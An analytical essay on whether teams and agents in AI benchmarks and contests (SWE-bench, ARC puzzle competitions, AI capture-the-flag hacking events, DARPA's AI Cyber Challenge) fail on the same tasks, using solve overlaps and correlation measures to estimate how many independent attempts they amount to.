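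A separate test suggests that the effects of scaffold and model do not add up independently. Liu and colleagues found nine cases in which two scaffolds had each run the same two models. In six of them, the gap between the scaffolds changed from one model to the other by more than the choice of tasks could explain. For example, EPAM's AI/Run agent solved 95 more tasks than SWE-agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but 51 more with Claude 4 Sonnet. The order reversed in two cases, one comparing AI/Run with AutoCodeRover and the other comparing it with Agentless, which did better than AI/Run with GPT-4o and slightly worse with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

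If such reversals are real, sharing a scaffold may help or hurt a team depending on its base model, and no single correction for the scaffold will work for every team. But the scores in Johnson and Helm's list suggest another explanation for the Agentless case. Agentless solved 194 tasks with GPT-4o and 254 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. AI/Run's entries averaged fewer with GPT-4o (127.5) but more with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (263). The 263 averages three entries from October 2024, December 2024 and February 2025, which solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks.

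In its October 2024 entries, AI/Run solved 135 tasks with GPT-4o and 198 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Against those entries, Agentless is ahead by 59 tasks with GPT-4o and 56 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the ranking no longer reverses. The reversal may have come from four months of further work by EPAM rather than from a scaffold suiting one model better than another.

Those three entries are the most extreme case of a wider problem. Liu and colleagues found five combinations of scaffold and model that appeared more than once, and scores for the same combination differed by 13, 15, 27, 41 and 116 tasks. The median difference of 27 is about a third of the median range between scaffolds. These differences probably reflect both run-to-run luck and development between the entries' dates. The statistical test for the reversals resamples the tasks but not the runs, so it doesn't account for either source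 of variation.

None of this measures how much a score would change if a team changed only its scaffold. Teams choose scaffolds and models together. A company with a large budget may pick the newest model, spend months fitting its scaffold to it, and pay for more attempts per task. The comparison would attribute the effects of all these choices to the scaffold. More teams, good and bad, also try popular models, so scores for those models tend to span a wider range.

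A fairer comparison needs one group to run every combination with the same effort. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) comes closer, with 27 evaluations of 14 models in two scaffolds on 50 tasks from Verified. But with so few tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about seven points, and estimates of the overlap between two entries would be rough. A common scaffold also may not suit every model. In SWE-agent, DeepSeek V3 solved 24% of the tasks and DeepSeek R1 solved none.

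### The missing labels

The missing model labels make it hard to group the entries into families. Only 61 of the 134 entries have a single usable label, and these are spread over 34 scaffolds and 30 models, covering 55 of the 1,020 possible combinations. The existing labels also need cleaning, since some entrants write "claude-sonnet-4" and others "claude-4-sonnet". Liu and colleagues had to infer the scaffolds from the entry names.

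Johnson and Helm could not derive a model family from the metadata for nearly half the entries in their list. These unlabelled entries are unlikely to be a random sample, as they include high-scoring commercial agents from Atlassian, Warp and Refact. The leaderboard would be much less varied than the labelled part suggests if most of them used a Claude model, and more varied if they used a wide mix. Giving each family one vote, as some climate scientists do with their models, would require guessing the families of the unlabelled entries.

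Execution logs might fill some of the gaps. Johnson and Helm trained simple classifiers on text from the logs, and the best identified the model family with 97% accuracy and the scaffold with 96% on tasks that were not in the training data. But the training data included the same entries' logs from other tasks, and the classifiers could often identify the individual entry too, with up to 89% accuracy. They may have learned to associate AI/Run's style with Claude, for example, without learning what Claude's work looks like in general. Their accuracy could be much lower on an unlabelled entry that was not in the training data.

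### Are the unsolved tasks broken?

All entries also share the same grading software. If a task's tests reject correct patches, all the teams will fail it, however independent they are. We would learn nothing about the teams or their models from those failures.

OpenAI, which helped create Verified, gave this as one of its reasons for abandoning the benchmark in 2026. It had run its o3 model on Verified 64 times and picked out 138 tasks that the model did not solve consistently. OpenAI reports that at least six engineers reviewed each task, and that at least 59.4% of the 138 had tests that would reject a working solution. Some tests require a detail that the issue never mentions, such as a particular function name, and others check for behaviour that the issue did not ask for.

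That makes at least 82 flawed tasks, more than the 51 that the top ten all failed, so at least 31 of the flawed tasks were each solved by at least one of the top ten. An agent can still pass a flawed test if it happens to write the patch the test expects, or it may remember the original one. OpenAI found that the leading models it tested could reproduce original fixes from the benchmark.

Liu and colleagues argue that defects are not the main reason for the shared results. When Verified was put together, before any of these agents existed, engineers estimated how long each task would take a person. They estimated under 15 minutes for 49% of the 285 tasks that all ten agents solved, compared with 14% of the 51 that none solved. They expected a third of those 51 to take over an hour. Broken tests alone would not obviously explain why the unsolved tasks looked so much harder to people.

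This is decent evidence that difficulty matters, but many of the same tasks could also have defects. A long, complicated fix can take more forms than a short one, which gives a narrow test more ways to reject a correct answer. The two studies also selected their tasks differently, and it is unclear how many of the 51 are among OpenAI's 82. All ten entries failed roughly seven tasks that people thought would take under 15 minutes, and those would be a good place to look for broken tests or a weakness that the entries share.

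Most of the overlap between the top two would remain even if all 51 of those tasks were broken. Removing them would lower the phi from 0.78 to 0.61 and raise the effective number for the average from 1.12 to 1.24.

If models have memorised some of the fixes, teams with entirely different scaffolds will solve the same tasks, which could inflate the overlap in their successes. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which models given only the text of an issue named the faulty file 76% of the time on Verified and 53% of the time on projects they had not seen. Older fixes have had longer to get into training data, so Liu and colleagues checked whether the top ten did better on them. They found no detectable effect, but a fix's age is only a rough stand-in for whether a model has seen it.

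### Ten agents in 2024

Two years before this evidence of convergence, agents on the leaderboards seemed to differ in which tasks they could solve. In *Diversity Empowers Intelligence*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) examined ten agents with similar scores from the smaller SWE-bench Lite leaderboard. The agents solved 26.6% of the tasks on average, but 54.3% of the tasks were solved by at least one agent and only 4.7% by all ten. The researchers concluded that different agents have different strengths and that a group could do far better than its best member.

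To see how much of this came from random variation between runs, they ran three of the agents ten times each with the same settings. The table compares these runs with the top ten entries on both leaderboards in Liu and colleagues' data. The last column is calculated, assuming as before that all tasks are equally hard.

| Group of ten | Average solved | Solved by at least one | Solved by all | Equivalent independent attempts |
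|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different agents, Lite, 2024 | 26.6% | 54.3% | 4.7% | 2.5 |
| Runs of Agentless, Lite | 20.4% | 34.7% | 9.0% | 1.9 |
| Runs of Aider, Lite | 21.7% | 38.0% | 10.7% | 2.0 |
| Runs of Moatless, Lite | 15.9% | 35.3% | 1.0% | 2.5 |
| Later top ten, Lite | 54.3% | 78.3% | 24.4% | 1.9 |
| Later top ten, Verified | 77.3% | 89.8% | 57.0% | 1.5 |

The ten different agents covered many more tasks than ten runs of any one agent. Some of that advantage came from higher scores rather than greater variety, because the repeated runs scored well below the same agents' leaderboard entries. Agentless averaged 20.4% in the repeated runs but had scored 27.3% on the leaderboard. After adjusting for average scores, the ten different agents were equivalent to about 2.5 independent attempts, no more than ten runs of Moatless were. The comparison is rough, since difficulty affects groups with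 different average scores differently, but it suggests that the ten agents were less diverse than they seemed.

Their origins support the same conclusion. At least seven of the ten used a version of GPT-4, and one, SIMA, was a modification of Moatless, another of the ten.

On Lite, the equivalent number has since fallen from 2.5 to 1.9, although Zhang and colleagues chose agents with similar scores and Liu and colleagues chose the top-scoring ones. By another measure, the later entries complement each other better. In 2024, of the tasks that a typical agent in the group failed, 38% were solved by at least one of the other nine. For the later top ten, which fail far fewer tasks, the figure is 53% on Lite and 55% on Verified.

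Using the union also requires a way to pick the right patch. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model review the patches from all ten agents and choose one for each task, it solved 35.7%, well below the union's 54.3%. Developers have since built this step into single entries. Trae, for example, used three models and a fourth to choose between them. That may be one reason the leading entries have converged. If each entry already tries several approaches and keeps the best, it will solve most of the tasks its rivals solve, even if they share no code.

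Together, the ten agents from 2024 solved 54.3% of Lite tasks, and all ten failed the other 45.7%. An average entry in the later top ten solves 54.3% by itself. Much of that gain must have come from new base models, so it does not show how close the ten agents came to the limit of what the 2024 models could do with better scaffolds.

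## The ARC puzzle competitions

To find out how much a group of teams missed, someone has to attempt the same tasks later with other methods. Researchers have done this with ARC, a set of visual puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019. Teams competed on the puzzles in 2020 and 2024, and on a harder version in 2025. Other systems have since scored far higher on both versions, so we can compare the entrants' results with what turned out to be possible. Many of those systems also had better models and much more money, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

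### Coloured grids and a hidden test

Each ARC puzzle usually shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, for example by moving objects as if gravity pulled them down. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and an answer counts only if every cell is right. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old puzzles should not help.

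*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, ARC-AGI-1, which has 1,000 puzzles, 800 of them public. The contests ranked entries on a private set of 100 that the entrants never saw, and ARC Prize uses another 100, the semi-private set, to test commercial models. Two people who tried the private set scored 97% and 98%, and together solved all 100 puzzles. Broken tasks, which complicate the SWE-bench results, are therefore unlikely to explain the failures of AI systems here.

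In the 2024 contest, each entry could run for up to 12 hours on one Nvidia P100 graphics processor, about $10 worth of computing. Entries had no internet access, so they could not use commercial models such as GPT-4o, which run only on their developers' servers.

### Nine hundred teams in 2020

The first contest drew 913 teams, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), and the best entry solved about 20% of the private puzzles. A later analysis of all the entries found that 49% of the puzzles were solved by at least one team. Pooling the entries added about 29 percentage points to the best score, compared with about 11 for pooling the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified.

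Under the calculation used for SWE-bench, which treats all tasks as equally hard, the 913 teams together solved only as many tasks as three independent teams with the winner's score would have, since 1 − 0.80³ = 0.49.

That assumption makes the number too low, and the results of the top two programs give some idea of by how much. Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, report that the two programs solved 21% and 19% of the puzzles, and a combination of them solved about 31%. If the combination kept every puzzle that either program solved alone, both programs solved 21 + 19 − 31 = 9% of the puzzles, whereas independent programs would have shared about 4%. The phi coefficient between their results is then 0.31. If differences in puzzle difficulty account for all of that correlation, and the solve probabilities follow a beta distribution, it would take five or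 six independent teams to reach 49%.

As with the SWE-bench leaders, the true effective number of independent teams could be far higher. Even 913 fully independent teams would have solved no more than 49% of the puzzles if no program of the time could solve the other 51.

The calculation also counts in teams as strong as the winner. If the typical team solved only 5% of the puzzles, it would take 13 independent teams of that standard to reach the same coverage.

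Lucky guesses push the number the other way by enlarging the union. Each entry could make three guesses per test grid, so 913 teams could make 2,739 even if each entered only once. A program that flips, crops or copies grids will sometimes be right without having found the rule, though colours chosen at random would almost never form the right grid. If each team had a one in a thousand chance of solving a given puzzle by luck, there would be a 60% chance that at least one of 913 independent teams would do so.

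The teams' methods are better evidence of dependence than any of these numbers. All the teams behind the 49% used some form of brute-force program search. The winning program had 142 hand-written grid operations, such as rotating a grid or extracting an object, and searched for sequences that reproduced the example pairs. The runner-up had 50 operations and used a genetic algorithm, which keeps altering and recombining its best candidates. No deep-learning entry scored above 1%. Contestants tried one general idea hundreds of times, so the 51 unsolved puzzles were weak evidence about what other ideas could solve.

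Two programs built on that idea could still differ a good deal. Moskvichev and colleagues tested the contest's top two programs on 160 easier puzzles of their own. The contest winner led by an average of 23 points, compared with two points in the contest.

### How test-time training spread

By the end of 2023 the best score had risen only to 33%. In 2024, 1,430 teams submitted 17,789 entries, and the top score reached 55.5%. Much of the improvement came from test-time training. For each new puzzle, the system trains a language model a little further on that puzzle's example pairs and on altered copies of them, then uses the adjusted model to predict the answer grid. No system that predicted grids directly without this step had scored above 11%.

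Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman, of the team MindsAI, pioneered the technique on ARC in 2023. They kept their 2024 code private, which made their score of 55.5% ineligible for a prize, but other teams developed their own versions. One of these teams, the ARChitects, won with 53.5%.

The leading teams used different base models. The ARChitects started from an Nvidia model with 8 billion parameters, MindsAI from a Salesforce model, and Guillermo Barbadillo, who came second with 40%, from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. This is the reverse of SWE-bench, where many teams put different scaffolds around the same few models. An evaluator who sorted these three teams by base model would call them unrelated, but all three used test-time training, so a puzzle unsuited to that method could have lowered all their scores.

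Teams could share code and data as well. Kaggle hosts hundreds of public notebooks from the 2024 contest, each a submission that anyone can copy and adjust. Test-time training works best with many practice puzzles, which had only a few public sources, such as Michael Hodel's program, which generates endless variations on the 400 training puzzles. We can't tell from the number of teams how many started from the same notebook. The organisers' accounts also give scores without a solve matrix, so we can't calculate phi between the entries.

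The hidden test also linked the teams. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) estimate in *ARC-AGI-2* that entrants received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private puzzles over four contests. Each score reveals very little, but over thousands of entries teams could tune their systems to those puzzles, as they can on SWE-bench.

### Writing programs and predicting grids

A system can solve an ARC puzzle by writing a program that reproduces the example pairs and running it on the new grid, or by predicting the answer grid directly. Researchers noticed in late 2023 that the two approaches solved quite different puzzles. In 2024 the best entries that used only one approach scored around 40%, and all the top entries combined both. Two independent methods that each solved 40% of equally hard puzzles would together solve 64%.

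A more recent system shows how large the overlap can be. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a solver that makes up to 29 attempts at a puzzle with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Some attempts write code, and others predict the grid from a text or picture of the puzzle. The solver made all 29 attempts on 130 of the public test grids. The counts below are calculated from the overlaps Land published.

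| | Some direct prediction correct | No direct prediction correct |
|---|---|---|
| Some program correct | 88 | 7 |
| No program correct | 13 | 22 |

The phi coefficient between the two approaches is 0.59. Direct prediction solved 101 grids and programs added seven, but the two approaches could solve mostly the same grids. Both used largely the same base models. These 130 grids were the harder ones, because the solver stops early when its first attempts agree.

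The solver stopped early on 37 grids because its first attempts agreed, and it was right on 36 of them. On the other grid, the first eight attempts all made the same simplifying assumption about a colour legend, and the solver never tried the rest. On one of the harder grids, 12 attempts gave the same wrong answer, eight gave a different wrong answer, and only one was correct.

In that case, another model read all the attempts and chose the right one. At least one attempt was correct on 86% of the 167 public test grids, but the final answers were correct on only 77%.

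### The 2025 contest

The harder version, ARC-AGI-2, keeps the format but often combines several rules in one puzzle. Its designers tried to leave out puzzles that brute-force search could solve. When ARC Prize tested the earlier winners on it, the 2020 program scored 1.6% and the ARChitects' 2024 entry scored 2.5%. Chollet and colleagues treat scores below 5% as noise.

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries. Nvidia's team, NVARC, won with 24.03%, followed by the ARChitects with 16.53% and MindsAI with 12.64%. No other team reached 7%. The top three entries all relied on refinements of test-time training and on combining several predictions. The ARChitects and MindsAI had been the two highest-scoring teams of 2024, and NVARC built its entry directly on the ARChitects' entry from that year.

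NVARC's result also shows that a low score can understate an approach's potential. The ARChitects' earlier entry scored only 2.5% on these puzzles. NVARC extended it with large amounts of synthetic training data and scored nearly ten times as much, using a base model of 4 billion parameters, half the size of the ARChitects'. NVARC's base model was newer and may have been better for its size, so the data may not account for the whole gain.

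The organisers have published a union only for 2020, so we cannot repeat the coverage calculation for the later contests. Some evidence suggests that a different approach would have added to the 2025 total. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, present a program search that uses no neural network and solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. It needs so little compute that they could run it alongside NVARC's published entry on the contest's hardware, and they report that the pair scored 31.53% on Kaggle's leaderboard. That figure is self-reported, and the leaderboard may use different puzzles from the final ranking, so we should not simply subtract NVARC's 24.03% from it.

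ARC Prize is holding another contest in 2026 and plans to announce the results on 4 December.

### Was there more to find?

The 2024 contest offered a $600,000 grand prize for a score of 85%, but many attempts over five months failed to reach it. Chollet and colleagues later called this "strong evidence that the solution does not yet exist". The table compares each contest with the scores that ARC Prize verified for Land's solver in February 2026.

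| Contest | Benchmark | Teams | Best score | Union | Verified in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | 913 | 20% | 49% | 94.5% |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 1,430 | 55.5% | Not published | 94.5% |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 1,455 | 24% | Not published | 72.9% |

The last column comes from the semi-private sets, while the best scores come from the private sets. The difference probably matters little for ARC-AGI-1, because the 2020 and 2024 winners scored 17% and 56% on the semi-private set, close to their contest results.

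The gaps are very large, but they don't measure what the entrants missed, because Land's solver used models that did not exist in 2020 or 2024 and had a much larger budget. It cost $11.40 per puzzle on ARC-AGI-1 and $38.99 on ARC-AGI-2, while the contest entries cost about 10 cents per puzzle in 2024 and the 2025 winner about 20 cents. We can judge whether the teams overlooked something only from later results that used resources similar to theirs.

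The evidence is fairly clear that the 2020 entries fell well short of what brute-force search could do. The best single entry using that method has since reached 40%, double the 2020 winner's 20% and most of the way to the 49% of puzzles that at least one 2020 entry solved. That improvement needed no new base model, although repeated scoring on the same private puzzles may have helped. The 49% figure was a much better guide to the method's potential than the winner's score, but it was no guide to other methods.

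The 2024 result is more ambiguous. Within weeks of the contest, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on the semi-private set at about $200 per puzzle, and 88% at about $20,000. But o3 was a new model that no entrant could have used, and it cost thousands of times more to run than the contest allowed, so its scores aren't evidence that the entrants could have got more out of their own models.

Small systems make a fairer comparison. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters, trained from scratch on ARC puzzles alone. Training it and producing the answers took a little over four hours on one Nvidia H100. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a similar but much cheaper system. Both scores are self-reported and come from the public puzzles, which are easier than the private ones.

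The ARChitects had already solved 72.5 out of 100 public puzzles in 2024. Cognizant's 76%, almost two years later, is only a small improvement, made with a much faster chip but a far smaller model. The 2024 leaders may have been quite close to the limit of what a small budget allows.

These small systems give more reason to think that the 2020 entrants overlooked a workable approach. Both are transformers, a design that dates from 2017, and neither needs a pretrained language model. The deep-learning entries of 2020 failed almost completely, at least partly because they lacked a better training method.

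### New models, bigger budgets and better methods

For commercial models, we can hold the base model roughly fixed and see how much other people's software added.

| Base model | Benchmark | Alone | With added software | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | ARC-AGI-1 | 5% | 43% | Not reported |
| Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-2 | 31% | 54% | $0.81, then $31 |
| GPT-5.2, then with two other models | ARC-AGI-2 | 52.9% | 72.9% | $1.90, then $38.99 |

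The first row is Ryan Greenblatt's. He had GPT-4o write thousands of candidate programs for each puzzle, tested them on the example pairs, and had the model debug the most promising ones. The second row is a system from the company Poetiq that repeatedly refines the model's answers, and the third is Land's.

If several teams had each given GPT-4o the same direct prompt, they would all have scored about 5%, and we would have learned nothing from their agreement about the other 38 points.

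It is harder to say how much of each gain came from a better method rather than more spending. Chollet and colleagues argue that a score now reflects both a method and a budget, since any search does better with more computing. They estimate that Greenblatt's approach could reach 85% if it tried about 100 million programs per puzzle, at a cost of several million dollars.

In Land's comparison, GPT-5.2 Pro, a more expensive version of GPT-5.2, scored 54.2% at $15.72 per puzzle, only 1.3 points more than the ordinary version, which cost about an eighth as much. Land's solver scored 18.7 points higher than Pro at about two and a half times the cost. This suggests that varied attempts and better selection helped more than extra spending on one model's reasoning would have. The comparison is not a clean test, though, because eight of the 29 attempts used models from other developers. Running GPT-5.2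 alone many times, with the same total budget and selection step, would separate the two effects better.

Training on similar puzzles may also have raised the commercial models' scores. While verifying Gemini 3, ARC Prize found that the model used the correct ARC colours for the numbers in a grid, even though the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. Chollet and colleagues conclude that its training data included a good deal of ARC material, but they cannot say how much this helped. Training on millions of similar puzzles gives a model an ability it did not have before, so a resulting higher score would not be evidence that earlier teams had overlooked anything.

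## An open hacking contest for AI agents

In March 2025, Palisade Research, where Petrov and Volkov work, tested whether many teams would find more ability in AI models than one team does. It opened two hacking contests to AI agents and offered prize money, hoping to attract teams with their own methods.

Petrov and Volkov give two main examples of evaluations that underestimated models. Meta's CyberSecEval 2 first reported success rates of 5% on one kind of memory bug and 24% on a more advanced kind, and Google's Project Zero raised these to 100% and 76% with straightforward changes to the agent. On InterCode-CTF, a set of high-school-level hacking puzzles, the original score was up to 40%, and Palisade's own team reached 92% after five weeks. Petrov and Volkov list GPT-4o as the model for both scores, but the benchmark's paper dates from 2023, before GPT-4o came out, so a newer model may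 account for part of the gain.

In both cases, a single later team found the missing performance. The examples are good evidence that a first attempt can fall far short, but they don't show how many teams an evaluator needs.

### Who entered

Both events were capture-the-flag contests (CTFs), in which each challenge hides a piece of text, the flag, that a team submits to prove it has solved the challenge. The first, AI vs. Humans, ran for 48 hours on the platform of Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company. Its 20 challenges covered cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Agents could solve all of them on their own machine.

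Palisade offered a prize pool of $7,500 and invited 14 AI teams, but only two accepted. None of the nine security startups it approached took part. Petrov and Volkov suspect that these companies either serve particular customers or have other ways to prove their worth. Another startup and three individuals volunteered uninvited. The entrants were therefore a small, self-selected group, and teams with quite different methods may have stayed away.

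The startup was Alias Robotics, and *CAI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) describes its agent. One of the invited teams, from an unnamed frontier AI lab, entered as FCT. The lab was evidently Anthropic, since *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (Anthropic, 2025) reports the same finishing place and number of solves for Claude.

| Agent | Entered by | Scaffold | Solved, of 20 |
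|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | Alias Robotics | Custom framework, about 500 hours of work | 19 |
| Palisade Claude Code | Palisade | Claude Code, off the shelf, with a prompt for CTFs | 19 |
| FCT | Anthropic, apparently | Several copies of Claude, with tools to read files and submit flags | 19 |
| imperturbable | An individual | Modified EnIGMA and Claude Code, 17 hours of work | 19 |
| Cyagent | Researchers | Not described | 18 |
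| Project S1ngularity | An individual | Not described | 14 |
| Palisade React&Plan | Palisade | Agent from Palisade's InterCode-CTF work | 14 |

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and EnIGMA is an open-source hacking agent. Of the four agents with 19 solves, two used Claude Code and a third was Anthropic's own. The fourth was CAI, whose team used Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its other Hack The Box tests because that model performed best. All four therefore probably relied mainly on Claude models.

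The work on the four agents ranged from 500 hours to little more than writing a prompt, but their scores were identical. When agents are this close to the maximum, the number of solves can't show what the extra work achieved. The contest broke ties by speed, and CAI came first among the AI teams because it found its last flag 30 minutes before the next AI team did. But Claude had started 32 minutes late because the Anthropic researcher responsible for launching it was moving into a new apartment.

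### Nineteen out of twenty

Suppose that all we know about two agents is that each solved 19 of the 20 challenges. If they missed the same one, both solved 95% of the challenges, and phi, the correlation between their results, is

(0.95 − 0.95²) / (0.95 × 0.05) = 1.

If they missed different ones, both solved 90%, and phi is

(0.90 − 0.95²) / (0.95 × 0.05) = −0.05.

For four agents with 19 solves each, the effective number for the average score is 1 if they all missed the same challenge and 4.75 if each missed a different one. The scoreboard totals are the same in both cases.

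Other accounts of the contest tell us which case it was. Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) reports that the AI teams together missed only one challenge, and Anthropic reports that every AI team failed it. The agents with 19 solves therefore solved exactly the same challenges, and phi is 1 for every pair of them. (Both accounts count eight AI teams, and Hack The Box puts five of them on 19. Petrov and Volkov's table seems to omit one.)

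The phi of 1 is inconclusive because it depends on one challenge, which all five agents missed. If each agent had missed one of the 20 challenges at random, the chance of all five missing the same one would be 1 in 160,000. But five unconnected agents could easily have produced the same result if that challenge was much harder than the other 19. That is plausible, because it also had the lowest solve rate among human teams, about 14%.

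A bootstrap would not show how weak the evidence is. When we draw 20 challenges with replacement, about 36% of the draws leave out the one that every agent missed. Phi is then undefined, because the agents' results do not vary. In every other draw it is exactly 1, so the interval would run from 1 to 1.

Some human teams solved the challenge, so it was not broken, but it may still have been too hard for the models. Hack The Box suggests that the agents could read code but not run it, or that the code was too heavily disguised, but says that neither explanation is confirmed. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports that EnIGMA has an interactive debugger, which lets it inspect a program as it runs, so the first explanation fits poorly with imperturbable's entry. CAI's failure is weaker evidence than the other failures because its team stopped the agent after three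 of the 48 hours.

### What the outside teams added

Palisade had expected much lower scores. It chose the challenges expecting its React&Plan agent to solve about half of them, based on similar older tasks. React&Plan solved 14, and an evaluator with only that agent would have missed five challenges that models of the same generation could solve. Petrov and Volkov take the higher scores as a sign that crowdsourcing is powerful.

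But Palisade's other agent also solved 19. No AI team solved the last challenge, so the outside teams solved nothing that Palisade's own two entries had not. In this contest, switching to an off-the-shelf scaffold gained as much as inviting everyone else. The outside teams' results did provide some evidence that 19 was not a fluke, and the contest gave Palisade a reason to try Claude Code. With harder challenges, the outside teams might also have solved some that Palisade's agents could not.

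### Three entries with one missing capability

The second event, Cyber Apocalypse, came a week later and was much harder. In 2025, this annual Hack The Box competition had 62 challenges and 8,129 human teams. Palisade invited the AI teams from the first event, but only CAI returned. Palisade also entered three agents of its own.

| Agent | Solved, of 62 |
|---|---|
| CAI | 20 |
| Palisade Claude Code | 5 |
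| Palisade Aider | 3 |
| Palisade React&Plan | 2 |

About two thirds of the challenges required the agent to interact with another machine, and Palisade's harness was not designed for that. The first contest could not have exposed this weakness, because all of its challenges ran locally.

Sorting these entries by agent name would have put Palisade's three in three different scaffold families, even though all three shared Palisade's way of connecting agents to the contest.

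CAI solved six times as many challenges as the other three did on average. If CAI had not entered and an analyst had treated the other three as independent, their average of 3.3 challenges, with a standard error of 0.9, would have looked like a fairly precise estimate of what AI agents could do.

Including CAI but counting four independent teams would still be misleading, because the plain average is 7.5 and CAI looks like an outlier that three other teams failed to match. Weighting the two teams equally raises the average to 11.7. This summarizes the two teams' results better, but it still gives half the weight to a harness that could not reach most of the challenges.

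The error is worse for the challenges that nobody solved. If one of these required a remote machine, Palisade's three agents were not equipped to reach it, and only CAI made a real attempt. An analyst who didn't know this might count four failed attempts and reasonably conclude that the challenge was too hard for AI. The effective number of attempts was close to one on about 41 of the 62 challenges.

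Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues stopped CAI after only three hours, when it was in 22nd place. It had dropped to 859th by the end of the event, which ran from 21 to 26 March. CAI might have solved many more than 20 challenges if they had left it running.

Petrov and Volkov attribute their agents' poor results to the harness, but the harness can't be the whole explanation. About 21 challenges did not need a remote machine, and Palisade's Claude Code agent must have missed at least 16 of them. A week earlier, it had solved 19 of 20 challenges, though those came from only two categories and their difficulty was chosen to suit AI agents.

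Petrov and Volkov also estimated from this event that AI could solve challenges that take a typical human participant about an hour. The estimate is better treated as a minimum, because there were only two teams, and one stopped early while the other could not reach most of the challenges.

### Later contests

A much larger contest, Hack The Box's NeuroGrid, followed in November 2025, with AI teams and human teams working on the same 36 challenges. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* counts 120 AI teams that attempted at least one challenge, 87 of which solved at least one. The best AI team solved 32. Three challenges went unsolved by every AI team, so the teams together solved 33, one more than the best team alone. The company published average solve rates by difficulty and subject, but not which teams solved which challenges. People could supervise the agents, so human skill also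 affected the results.

The top human team solved all 36 challenges, so the three remaining ones were possible. *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025), a write-up by the fifth-placed entrant, names them. Two involve exploiting flaws in compiled programs, where 0ca thinks agents struggle partly because the debugger produces so much text that it fills the model's context. Other entrants may have had the same problem if they used similar debugging tools, though the explanation is one competitor's impression.

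0ca also listed which model and scaffold solved each challenge. The first combination, a free Grok model in 0ca's own scaffold, BoxPwnr, solved eight challenges. Stronger models in BoxPwnr solved ten more, four of them with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same Claude model solved another five in Cursor, a coding tool, and Claude Code solved three more. OpenAI's Codex, with a GPT-5.1 model, then solved another four.

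A solve matrix with one row per team would put all of this in a single row, even though 0ca's four scaffolds provide more variety than three Palisade entries with the same connection problem. We can't attribute each gain to the change of scaffold alone, because the later tools had more time, attempted only the challenges the earlier ones had left unsolved, and in some cases were prompted by 0ca to continue when they gave up.

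*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner comparison from a university contest with 17 new challenges, in which four agent frameworks were each run with three Claude models. The frameworks all scored similarly low with the weaker models, but their scores diverged with stronger ones. Two of the frameworks, from New York University (NYU) and the Cybench benchmark, failed the web challenges even with the strongest model, largely because their tools could not maintain an interactive session with a website. Separate developers had left out much the same capability, so teams can have the same weakness even when they use different frameworks.

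The best agent in that study failed five challenges by itself, but it solved two of them when its developers later gave it occasional help. In one case the agent had used its whole budget trying to open a program that needed a display, which its environment did not have. A person told it to examine the code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked and prompted it to look more widely. The original failure was therefore poor evidence of what the model could do with better support.

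CSAW, a student-run cybersecurity event, comes closer to collecting the data we need. According to Xi and colleagues, its AI contest records a 1 or 0 for every team on each challenge and requires conversation logs or agent records as proof of how the team got there. In 2025 creativity counted for half the marks and solved challenges for only 30%, which gave teams a reason to try something unusual, but students in the classroom track still mostly preferred simple prompting with tools and retries. A related contest, CSAW's *Agentic Automated CTF 2025* (2025), gives entrants a baseline agent to build on, which makes entering easier but could lead many teams to share one scaffold.

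Stanford AIMS's *NYU CTF Bench*, a leaderboard rather than a live contest, is the closest thing to a public solve matrix for hacking agents. It lists challenge-level results for 15 submissions. Those results would be enough to calculate phi for every pair of submissions, but not to tell whether a correlation came from a shared scaffold or from the difficulty of the challenges.

Live contests are also becoming less useful for this purpose. Phi is undefined for teams that solve everything or nothing, so a contest can measure teams' similarity only if its challenges are neither too easy nor too hard for them. In April 2025, Anthropic entered Claude in two of the hardest CTFs, and it solved nothing in either. By November, *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reported that GPT-5 had finished 25th in an elite contest, ahead of 93% of the human competitors. *CTFs in the AI Era* (Include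 Security, 2026) reports that 16 teams solved every challenge at the 2026 BSidesSF contest and that the top ten had fully automated their work.

People and agents now also often compete on the same team. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in Hack The Box's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark had at least one agent account. Such a team's solves combine the work of its people and agents, so we would need separate records for each agent to compare their failures.

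## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

In the AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, asked teams to build systems that find and repair security flaws in open-source software. It did not allow human help, unlike several other hacking contests, where such help makes it hard to tell what the agents did by themselves. Of the 42 teams that entered, seven reached the 2025 final, where their systems ran unattended for about 143 hours. The finalists had to publish their code, which DARPA links to in its archive, so we can see what the systems had in common before we look at any results.

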